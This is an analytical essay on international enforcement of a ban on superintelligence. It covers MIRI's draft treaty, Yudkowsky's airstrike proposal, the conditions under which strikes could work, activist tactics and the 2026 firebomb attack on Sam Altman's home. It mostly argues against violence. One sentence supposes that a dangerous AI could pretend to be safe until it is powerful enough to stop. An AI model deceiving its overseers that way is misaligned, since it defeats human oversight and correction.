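In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, TIME published Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*. He wanted governments to agree to shut down all large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. He also wanted them to cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and to lower the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, other countries should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

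Yudkowsky added in the same article that allied nuclear powers should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs. Some readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes. He later explained that he meant the risk that a country would answer a conventional strike with nuclear weapons, and that he supports the taboo against using them first. His explanation fits the wording, but he also ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that he wanted people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his policy might cause.

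### MIRI's draft agreement

A few months later, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered a draft text that borrowed from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. MIRI published a much more detailed draft in November 2025. Members of Congress had been asking for concrete proposals, according to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

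*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* drafts a treaty whose members would promise not to develop superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how close superintelligence is, members would also give up work that brings it materially closer. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern by consensus, and a technical body would run monitoring.

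The limits on training depend on the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs during a training run:

| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer submits its code and data, uses only approved methods, and needs permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
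| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used about three times the maximum, and 50 to 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. Under the treaty, people could keep using those models but not improve them much.

Within 120 days, owners would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic speed of about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. An unmonitored owner could therefore train small models, but training a prohibited one would be impractical. Yudkowsky and Soares's book suggested a limit of eight chips, according to Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, and MIRI's drafters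 think the limit might have to fall to that level.

Limits on computing power would lose their effect if algorithms kept improving. The drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, it would be 81 times smaller after four years, and the 16 unmonitored chips could do in nine days what had taken them two years. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI and on more efficient AI chips. The drafters admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep the limits effective.

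A member that suspected a violation could request an inspection at short notice. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's approval, up to 20 times a year. An accused state would have five days to explain itself. If the Council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

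Members could take these actions, which include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes, against any state, including those that had not signed. Except in emergencies, they would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attacker would have to announce its targets and what would make it stop, and it could not seize territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

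A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its AI chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Members could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. The drafters concede that no government is ready to sign the treaty. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a gradual path that begins with a joint promise not to use AI for attacks such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

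### Lawful and unlawful force

Yudkowsky defended the use of force again in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, written in April 2026 after the firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home. He accepts that all law rests on violence, since someone who refuses to pay taxes and then refuses to go to jail will eventually face armed police. But he says people can stay safe from legal force by learning the rules and following them, which they can't do with a stranger who may attack them for reasons of his own. He wants the force behind a ban on superintelligence to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided".

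He also thinks the law has to be international because the harm would spread worldwide. Customers can decide for themselves whether to use a product that endangers only them, and each city can make its own rules about cigarette smoke, but data centres would endanger everyone even if they were legal only in Iceland.

One commenter agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilante attacks, but denied that states always provide it. When Parliament fought Charles I in the English Civil War, it was defending established rules against a king who broke them. A treaty could have the same problem. If its members bombed an enemy's unmonitored data centre and ignored an ally's, the force would come from states, but nobody could avoid it just by learning the rules. Yudkowsky's argument therefore supports only a treaty that its members enforce evenly.

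He also wants states to say exactly what they would attack, because wars have started when one side failed to foresee that the other would fight. He cites a view that Hitler took Britain's polite diplomatic warnings over Poland in 1939 as conciliatory, and another that Saddam Hussein misjudged how the world would react to his invasion of Kuwait in 1990. The Polish example is doubtful, since Britain had publicly guaranteed Poland's independence months earlier and Hitler may have thought it was bluffing. Even a clear warning can't prevent a war if the other side doesn't believe it. Kuwait is a better example, because an American ambassador had told Saddam that the United States took no position on his border dispute.

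### A data centre in North Korea

If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, Yudkowsky would have diplomats tell it sincerely that the project terrifies the United States and China, and that they will destroy the data centre with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. If North Korea refused, they would strike. Yudkowsky says the country has about 50 nuclear bombs, but he doubts that it would retaliate with them, because its leaders know what would happen to them if it did. He would accept the risk because otherwise any nuclear-armed state could break a ban that protects everyone.

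Some invented numbers show what this judgement depends on. Let d be the chance that the data centre would otherwise cause human extinction, q the chance that a strike prevents this, n the chance of nuclear retaliation and K the number of people whom retaliation would kill. With eight billion people alive, the strike saves lives on average if

d > nK / (q × 8 billion)

Suppose that n is 20%, q is 50%, and a North Korean attack would kill ten million people. The strike is worthwhile if d is above 0.05%. If the data centre were in Russia and a nuclear war would kill two billion, d would have to be above 10%. A reader commenting on the TIME article wrote that most people would find Yudkowsky's proposals deranged if the risk were about 1%, and would support them if it were above 50%. By the calculation above, a 1% risk would justify striking North Korea but not Russia.

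The one-in-2,000 figure should worry supporters of the plan because it would allow attacks on many harmless buildings, each with a new risk of retaliation. Five strikes on nuclear-armed states, each with an independent 20% chance of nuclear retaliation, would carry a 67% chance of at least one nuclear attack. A sensible coalition would therefore demand much better evidence than the formula requires.

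Yudkowsky and Soares expect that most states would never need to be threatened. They think superintelligence would almost certainly kill its makers too, so a government that understood this would have no reason to build it. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they argue that people who imagine a state defying the treaty are assuming its leaders expect a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They add that even a leader who doubted the danger would hesitate to defy a united coalition of great powers. The remaining risk is a leader who doubts both the danger and the coalition's threats.

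North Korea has some reason to doubt such threats. It left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but nobody bombed its reactors, partly because its artillery could hit Seoul. The coalition would have to convince North Korea that this time an attack would follow.

### What has to be true for a strike to work

The case for a strike depends on several conditions:

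| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The site holds a dangerous AI project | The intelligence is wrong |
| The attackers act in time | They argue for too long, or the project has already sent its model elsewhere |
| The strike destroys something hard to replace | The owner has spare chips or other sites |
| The ban is holding elsewhere | A member is cheating, so the strike only removes its competitor |
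| The target can't rebuild in secret | It moves the work underground |
| The target doesn't escalate | It believes it has to retaliate |
| Other states see the strike as enforcement | They see aggression, then leave the treaty or hide their own chips |

A treaty makes some of these conditions easier to meet. David Abecassis, who drafted MIRI's agreement with three others, had argued in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that sabotage would probably only slow AI development, but he was considering rich countries with many data centres and a steady supply of chips. Under the treaty, nobody could legally sell chips to a holdout, so a sabotaged holdout might need years to replace what it lost. No other project would be free to take its place.

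Finding the site may be harder. The drafters think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think detection may become quite difficult below 100. The coalition would therefore depend on dangerous projects needing a lot of hardware, and on the research ban to keep them from needing less.

A strike could also harm bystanders who use the same data centre. In March 2026, attacks hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Some banks reported outages, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026), and Amazon advised customers to move their work to servers in other regions. This advice shows that a well-connected owner could easily carry on after losing one site. Under MIRI's draft, members would keep AI chips apart from other computers, mainly to make monitoring easier,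 but a government that expected an attack might deliberately put its AI chips next to a hospital's servers.

### What earlier treaties and strikes achieved

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many experts once feared. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that states can restrain a dangerous technology. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built bombs despite the treaty. The world has survived those failures, whereas MIRI's drafters believe a single superintelligence anywhere could be fatal. The precedent therefore shows that a treaty can do a great deal to limit the spread of a dangerous technology, but not that it can prevent every violation, as the AI treaty would need to.

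MIRI's drafters also cite treaties that set limits below what states already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the great powers scrap dozens of large warships. It also shows that such limits can fail, because Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and a new naval race followed.

Force has been used before to keep a country from getting nuclear weapons. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in a single raid in 1981, and Yudkowsky thinks Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. Some historians think the reactor was poorly suited to making bombs and that the raid made Saddam Hussein try harder to get them. Iraq did go on to build a larger, secret programme. Inspectors uncovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War and then dismantled it, backed by sanctions and the threat of further attacks.

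The drafters cite a later episode as a precedent for Protective Actions. In 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days because it had obstructed the inspectors. The bombing was meant to support the inspections, but it ended them. The inspectors had left beforehand and did not return for four years. In 2003 the United States and its allies, acting on bad information, invaded Iraq over weapons it no longer had.

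Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent for this kind of enforcement. Early American estimates of how long the strike would delay Iran's programme ranged from a few months to two years, and Iran responded by suspending cooperation with international inspectors. The drafters acknowledge that precedents show a measure is possible, not that it will work. An AI project might be easier to stop than a nuclear programme because very few companies can make the best chips, but its algorithms are easier to save than a reactor.

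### Countries that never signed

The strongest legal objection is that Yudkowsky's plan would involve attacking countries that had never agreed to the treaty. A reader responding to the TIME article pointed out that this went well beyond a treaty "with teeth". The engineer John Alioto raised the same problem in an April 2026 debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira, *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* Alioto complained that the proposal made no exception for allies, and asked whether the coalition would bomb a data centre under the Kremlin. Shapira replied that every enforced law ultimately relies on force against those who break it, so proposing one is not a call for violence.

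Shapira is right that a conditional threat differs from a call to attack someone. But a country that never signed has broken no promise and had no vote on the rule. Yudkowsky himself has called it extraordinary for an alliance to declare that it would strike a non-signatory. He defends the idea as the only way to avoid giving every country a veto over everyone's survival.

The UN Security Council can authorise force against any country, including one that has not signed the treaty, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes it. Without the Council's approval, MIRI's drafters rely on the right of self-defence, which they think may have to include pre-emptive action. Most international lawyers would call a strike on an unfinished AI project preventive and reject the claim of self-defence. The strike could therefore be illegal under the UN Charter even if it were predictable and avoidable,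 and so lawful in Yudkowsky's sense. Cyberattacks might raise fewer legal difficulties. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* notes that the vast majority of cyber operations probably fall short of a use of force, although other legal limits apply.

### Who decides

Under MIRI's draft, if a developer trained a model above the limits without permission, members would assume that the developer was trying to build superintelligence, so enforcers would not have to prove intent. This makes the line much clearer than MAIM's, but even a project smaller than DeepSeek-V3 could cross it.

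A member with "credible evidence" could attack without the Council's approval, and the Council would review the attack afterwards. Because the Council acts by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block an inspection on its own soil, a finding that it had cheated or a judgement against its own airstrike. Other countries would have no such protection. The drafters think this arrangement reflects where power over AI lies, and doubt that the two governments would sign anything else. But if one of them cheated, the other would have to rely on threats much like MAIM's, though with better information.

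### A permanent enforcer

Some people fear whoever would enforce an AI treaty more than they fear AI. A commenter on *Draconian measures can increase the risk* argued that controlling AI would take a global government strong enough to suppress any opposition and win nuclear wars. The commenter added that this government would have to be more intrusive than the nuclear regime, because data centres are easier to hide, and would probably need advanced AI of its own.

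Yudkowsky replies that people in the 1940s and 1950s also thought only a world dictatorship could stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected reactors for decades without controlling people's daily lives. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, he and Soares add that governments already regulate many things, and that banning one more technology would hardly add to their power. MIRI's drafters admit monitoring chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. But they think the present course is worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might leave one to ten people in control of it.

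These replies are convincing as long as dangerous AI needs rare and expensive chips. If some research continued despite the ban and algorithms kept improving, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, eventually perhaps those in people's homes. The drafters say this might not be possible and would certainly be undesirable.

The treaty would also be hard to end. It has no expiry date, and the Council can relax it only by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place after most countries thought the danger had passed. The drafters want restrictions to last until certain conditions are met, such as a long record of solving safety problems, but they leave the details open. A fixed renewal date would make a permanent enforcer less likely, but it would also give every government a date to prepare for.

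### Cooperation that ends in coercion

The plan is cooperative among its members, who would accept the same limits on training, let rivals inspect their data centres and agree in advance to what would happen if they cheated. Christiano's test allows this kind of openly announced exception. The treaty is adversarial toward any country that refuses to join, since it makes members safer by denying that country chips and, if necessary, destroying its data centres.

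The balance between cooperation and coercion could change with the terms offered to members. Members could keep using AI chips under supervision and buy new ones, which gives a hesitant government a reason to join even without a threat. But India, for example, would have to accept rules that Washington and Beijing could change without its consent. Giving such countries seats on the Council would probably leave fewer holdouts to coerce, though each new seat would add another veto.

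## Campaigners and AI companies: cooperation, confrontation and violence

No government is ready to sign a treaty like MIRI's, so people who want one must first win support for it. They also have to decide how to treat the companies building AI. Some work for the companies, do joint research with them or lobby their executives in private. Others blame the companies in public, protest outside their offices and call for laws against what they are trying to build.

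### Working on the inside

Until recently, most people who worried about AI tried to influence companies and governments from within. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, written in late 2025, credits them with persuading leading companies to give safety researchers substantial computing power, and with helping to produce President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act. President Trump later rescinded the order, and the European Union planned to weaken and delay its law.

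Work inside AI companies can also speed up the technology it is meant to restrain. Christiano's method of training models on people's ratings is a technique for making AI do what people want. Sterri and Skjelbred observe in *Automation and Its Discontents* that such techniques have arguably been crucial in making AI systems useful enough to sell. An insider can reply that the company would otherwise have hired somebody less careful. That is reasonable for one engineer but less so for a whole movement, because a company can't easily replace hundreds of its best researchers at once.

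PauseAI, a protest group founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Felix de Simone, an organiser at its American counterpart, told Transformer that "we shouldn't trust industry, nor should we allow it to set the narrative". De Simone, who had worked in environmental policy, compared AI companies to Exxon, which he said had knowingly lied about fossil fuels. He also criticised people in AI safety who see some companies as good and others as bad, saying that all of them are in the same race.

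The Exxon comparison is only partly fair, since the heads of several AI companies have warned the public about their own products. But de Simone has good reason to doubt that the industry will accept strict laws. In August 2025 a network of political funds called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry and oppose those who don't. Its backers include OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Campaigners can still work with a company as long as outsiders can check what it does.

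### Tegmark's two camps

In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark divides people who fear AI into two camps. Camp A would race to build superintelligence safely, and Camp B opposes the race because it could end in extinction, tyranny or a technology nobody can control. He uses two public statements to tell them apart. People from both camps signed a 2023 warning about extinction from AI, and the signatories included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. A 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. Tegmark offered it to the heads of all the leading American AI companies, and none signed.

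Camp A also tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to want binding standards like those for medicines, which a company can't sell until independent experts have approved them.

Tegmark doesn't think people's employers determine which side they are on. One employee of a top company told him he would have signed the 2025 statement if he had not feared for his career. Tegmark invited such people to promise to sign if a certain number of their colleagues did, which is a sensible answer to a trust game because nobody has to go first. An OpenAI employee replied that no colleague should feel afraid to sign, but others answered that he couldn't promise how future employers would react. He declined to sign the statement himself. He thought that nobody could say where ordinary AI research ends and work on superintelligence begins, and that a ban would push the work into secrecy.

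Some readers belonged to neither camp. One wanted to seek worldwide coordination while preparing for AI development to be rushed if that failed, and thought that a relatively responsible company shouldn't stop alone. A member of PauseAI thought someone at Anthropic could reasonably sign the statement and keep their job, and wanted to cooperate with such a person.

These replies suggest that Tegmark's division is better for classifying policies than people. A researcher inside a company may want a ban above all but doubt that one is coming, and the campaign would lose a useful ally by treating that researcher as an opponent. But the division does expose a real disagreement that a vague shared concern about "AI safety" can hide, and it is fair to ask a company's staff which laws they would support.

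### Appealing to the public

Outside campaigners hope that public opinion can counter the industry's money. In a British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, 72% of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. Favouring regulation takes much less commitment than joining a protest, however, and Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, has said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

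The writer Anton Leicht thinks a mass movement would end up with crude slogans and unworkable proposals, and that association with eccentric protesters would hurt reasonable organisations. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, expects an alliance with other opponents of AI to fill up with passionate people who misunderstand the problem, and gives arguments about data centres' water use as an example. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, replies that experts underestimate the public. She thinks climate campaigners could disagree about tactics because they all wanted less warming. Striking screenwriters, neighbours of data centres and people who fear extinction share no comparable goal.

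Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which combined popular support with pressure on Parliament. The campaigners won even though slavery was profitable and deeply embedded in the economy. But they founded their committee in 1787, the ban on the slave trade came 20 years later, and slavery itself lasted into the 1830s, which is too slow for someone who fears an AI takeover within three years.

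### The appearance of seeking power

Richard Ngo was working at OpenAI when he published *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), a warning that applies to both insiders and outsiders. The first of its three claims is that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. The community raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students, and tries to keep research and model weights from being released. Every effective group does some of this, but Ngo thinks AI safety does more of it than most because its members care about results, feel great urgency and doubt that the rest of the world will act in time.

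Ngo's second claim is that society resists people who seem to be gathering power. Outsiders can't see motives, and selfish people also give noble reasons, so it makes sense to judge a proposal partly by who would gain control. He counts criticism of billionaire funding and the rise of an open-source AI movement as examples of this resistance. His third claim is that seeking power will become more of a gamble as AI grows more important, because success will bring more power but people who are extremely good at winning power struggles will also join in. People who worried about safety had already helped to found three leading AI companies.

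Ngo recommends work that others can accept as legitimate, such as informing the public and preventing anyone from gaining too much power. He also wants campaigners to care more about whether decision-makers are competent than about whether they already fear AI, since evidence of danger will persuade competent people later. Above all, he warns against believing that it is one's job to "ensure" that AI goes well. Someone who believes this will want to control anybody who might interfere. Those people will resist, which will make the believer more anxious and more eager for control.

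A later reviewer gave Ngo's post a score of zero but did not dispute its facts. The reviewer argued that American politics polarises any prominent issue and that only electoral reform could change this. On this view, campaigners must choose between keeping AI obscure, which makes laws unlikely, and making it prominent, which divides voters.

This is a good argument against expecting politeness to prevent polarisation. It doesn't answer Ngo's main point, which is about resentment of a group that seems to want control. The group's own conduct affects that resentment much more than it affects a split between Republicans and Democrats. The climate comparison also gives the reviewer less support than it first seems to, because, as several readers of Tegmark's essay pointed out, climate change is much less partisan outside the United States. De Simone wants to avoid the American pattern by appealing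 to both parties, which takes little effort to try but may not work.

### Exploiting accidents and job losses

A serious AI accident might do more to bring about a ban on dangerous research than years of argument. Cappelen and colleagues therefore conclude in *AI Survival Stories* that safety work that prevents small accidents may keep the public complacent and make governments less likely to impose a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred, in the same journal, *Philosophy of AI*, summarise the proposed alternative as allowing accidents to happen and then using them to win a ban.

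They object that this would expose people to serious harm for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. It might not work either. A company could describe a small accident as a fault it has already fixed, while a very large one might leave nobody able to impose a ban. There might also be no warning if a dangerous AI pretends to be safe until it is powerful enough to stop.

Campaigners would also have to keep their inaction secret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a ban is 10% without an accident and 15% after one, but falls to zero if the public learns that campaigners let the accident happen. If the chance of discovery is above one third, letting the accident happen makes a ban less likely. Safety staff at several companies would have to keep quiet, so discovery seems quite likely.

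The history of drug safety suggests a more honest approach. In the early 1960s the regulator Frances Kelsey kept the drug thalidomide off the American market while it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere. Congress still responded to the disaster by tightening drug laws in 1962. Kelsey's success at home made her a more convincing advocate of strict rules, and campaigners who try to prevent AI accidents can likewise demand a ban when an accident happens anyway.

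Sterri and Skjelbred prefer to exploit job losses. They argue that mass unemployment would be harder to dismiss as a technical fault, and would bring unions and small businesses into the campaign. They think the losses have to come quickly, because slow change lets governments buy off discontent and lets workers blame themselves for failing to retrain. They write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," so in the short run campaigners might support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a basic income.

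They admit that this is ethically dubious and could backfire. Unemployed experts might misuse AI, angry voters might choose authoritarian governments, and instability could raise the risk of war. They still think it is better than exploiting accidents, because most people accept that a firm may replace workers with machines if it gives them proper notice. But such a firm wants cheaper production and accepts job losses as a side effect, whereas a campaigner who wants workers to suffer so that they will be angry enough to demand a ban is using their suffering as a means.

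Sterri and Skjelbred's timing is also doubtful. They expect mass automation to come before the most dangerous systems, since investors will fund development only if products sell. But AI companies plan to automate their own research early, so an intelligence explosion could begin at those companies while most other people still have jobs.

The plan also requires deception. Sterri and Skjelbred recognise that nobody can credibly lead a workers' revolt against a process they have encouraged. They suggest that some people would speed up automation while others built alliances with unions, but leave open whether this could work without becoming public, which would defeat the plan. Christiano's test of integrity excludes this sort of plan. Campaigners could instead openly warn workers about job losses, support help for those affected and ask for workers' backing.

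### Breaking the law without violence

PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Elmore threw out two activists who wanted to use civil disobedience, and that they founded Stop AI in 2024. One of them later went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. In December 2025 he went to jail for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.

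Michael Trazzi, who fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices, told Transformer that companies can easily ignore a one-day protest. A hunger strike harms only the striker, but a commenter on one essay against violence called it borderline violent because it puts moral pressure on the people inside. That stretches the word too far, since the company's staff remain free to disagree and carry on with their work.

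The effects of civil disobedience are harder to judge. Rogers says that a movement's most confrontational members can draw attention to its cause or discredit everyone in it. She cites Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the roadblocks, but Social Change Lab credits them with greatly raising interest in insulation. More moderate groups then won changes in policy. Energy prices also rose sharply around that time, so the protests may have been only partly responsible. Rogers adds that violence is more likely to bring down a whole movement.

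### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors allege that a 20-year-old Texas man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco early on 10 April 2026 and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) reported that the suspect was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman. California charged him with attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. According to Local News Matters, the US attorney said the government would treat the attack as domestic terrorism "if the evidence shows" that the suspect meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

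The accused pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May (Rodriguez, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026). His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. On 8 July, a judge scheduled the preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). No court had yet established what he did or why.

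PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years, including one in December 2025 that said it was "time to actually act". PauseAI said none of the messages explicitly called for violence, although it had flagged one as ambiguous. Stop AI said he asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when the answer was a firm yes.

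The previous November, OpenAI had told staff to shelter in place after callers informed the police that one of Stop AI's founders was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. He had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another of the group's leaders in a dispute during which, Goldman reports, he suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI says it removed both of its founders in 2025. A rule against violence evidently can't guarantee that everyone who joins will obey it, but in this case members did enforce it against a founder.

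### Does the belief lead to violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, blames people she calls AI doomers. If prominent people keep insisting that extinction is imminent, she told Goldman, "it should not be surprising when someone is driven to extreme action". She thinks such talk can radicalise anxious young people looking for a purpose, even if nobody calls for violence.

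This is different from claiming that anyone who believes in the danger *ought* to attack AI companies. That claim is wrong for the reasons given for the break-even condition, but someone who is ill or desperate can still act on a bad inference. The document prosecutors describe is some evidence that fear of extinction influenced the accused, though his lawyer's account of psychosis makes it hard to say how much.

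Very few people who fear AI have attacked anybody, but even a tiny proportion of a large audience can be several people. If one believer in five million turned violent, there could be about ten attackers among 50 million people convinced by a campaign. Other movements have had the same problem. Many people believe that abortion kills children, and a few of them have bombed clinics. Environmentalism has had millions of peaceful supporters, but a small number of arsons and other acts of sabotage gave rise to the word "ecoterrorism".

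Scholars of political violence have found that people are more likely to turn to it when they perceive a real injury, believe they have no lawful way to stop it, and can identify someone to blame. Fear or anger alone rarely leads to violence. The Luddites, skilled English textile workers, destroyed nearly 1,000 knitting frames in the first three months of their campaign in 1811. Machines threatened their livelihoods, and no institution offered them a remedy. The violence seems to have receded in the decades after governments introduced regulation and welfare, though historians dispute how much of the decline those reforms explain.

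AI could recreate these conditions, for example by taking away jobs faster than governments can retrain people or change the law. And when an algorithm refuses someone a benefit, nobody in particular seems to have made the decision, so people may turn their anger on whoever is visible, such as an executive or a local politician. Four days before the attack on Altman's home, somebody fired 13 shots into the house of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". The note did not mention superintelligence or extinction, so toning down talk about existential risk would not remove every motive for attacks.

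Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, advises governments and companies to engage with peaceful critics of AI. He told Goldman that the Luddites turned to violence after people ignored their concerns. Treating all opponents of AI as potential terrorists would make it seem that they have no lawful way to be heard, and could increase the violence it was meant to prevent. For the same reason, campaigners should avoid saying that governments will never listen, which could make frightened people think they have nothing left to try. They can still say that the risk is high, because that leaves room for lawful action. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said the attack made nonviolent organising more important because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

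### What an attack would do to the cause

Most campaigners think violence would make catastrophe more likely. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues that campaigners can compete with states and companies in a debate but would quickly lose a physical fight. Like Yudkowsky, it predicts that AI development would continue elsewhere after an attack, since the industry has thousands of researchers on several continents.

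An attack would also damage efforts that might slow AI down. Companies would probably shut out their critics, cancel outside audits and treat worried employees as security threats. Governments could make decisions in secret and use the attack to justify surveillance of peaceful groups. The Chinese government, which doesn't tolerate violence by private groups, might refuse to deal with anyone connected to the movement. Frightened executives might speed up AI development, hoping that a technological lead would make them safe. Unlike a state enforcing a published treaty, a private attacker also gives people no rule they could follow to avoid being attacked.

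The essay offers these as predictions, without data, and some are more plausible than others. One commenter pointed out that nobody who favoured violence was likely to appear and correct the essay's mistakes. Another thought the public could continue to distinguish a violent fringe from the wider movement, as it mostly has with environmentalism. The events of 2026 give each side some support. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened, and she had to answer questions about a man her group barely knew. But a Senate subcommittee held its hearing on rogue AI five months later, so one attack did not stop politicians from taking up the issue, though repeated attacks could do far more damage.

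England's Swing Riots of 1830 are a better historical case for violence than the one the commenters offered. Farm workers smashed threshing machines, and economic historians have found that this materially delayed the machines' spread in the affected counties. The workers wanted to protect their own jobs, so a local delay helped them. Someone trying to prevent human extinction would gain nothing if dangerous AI development just moved elsewhere.

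The essay argues that a rise in the risk of extinction from 98% to 99% would be an enormous loss, because it would halve humanity's chance of survival. An attack could therefore make matters worse, even though people who think catastrophe is almost certain may feel that it can't.

### Evidence from nonviolent movements

The best-known evidence that nonviolence works is in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, which was popular with members of Stop AI. They compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, end a foreign occupation or win independence for a territory. Each had at least 1,000 participants, and just over 100 were mainly nonviolent. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its full goal within about a year of its peak and had clearly contributed to the result. By that standard,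 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference mainly to the number of participants. More people are able and willing to join a nonviolent campaign, and the average one had about 200,000 participants, four times as many as the average violent campaign. Soldiers and officials are also more likely to have relatives and friends in a large and varied crowd, and may then refuse orders.

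The figures compare campaigns that arose in different conditions, so they may make nonviolence look more effective than it is. People may choose nonviolence where the government is already weak or reluctant to shoot. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to adjust for such differences statistically, but nobody can measure all of them. Success has also become rarer. Chenoweth later found that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded since 2010, compared with about 8% of violent ones.

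Unlike most campaigns in the study, a campaign against superintelligence seeks a change in policy, which may be easier to win than a change of rulers. But a ban on superintelligence has to hold in every country that could build it, whereas a campaign to overthrow a dictator has to succeed in only one. AI protests have also been small. Chenoweth observed that hardly any campaign failed once 3.5% of the population had actively taken part, or about 12 million people in the United States. The violent campaigns in the study were mostly armed rebellions, so their results are not a direct estimate of what a lone attacker would achieve.

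The explanation may apply to AI companies better than the percentages do. Just as a dictator depends on obedient soldiers, an AI company depends on a few thousand highly skilled people who could work elsewhere. Peaceful campaigners can try to persuade them to speak up, refuse certain projects or resign, as some did in 2026. An attack on their colleagues would probably make them unite behind the company.

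## Slowing down among competing companies

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

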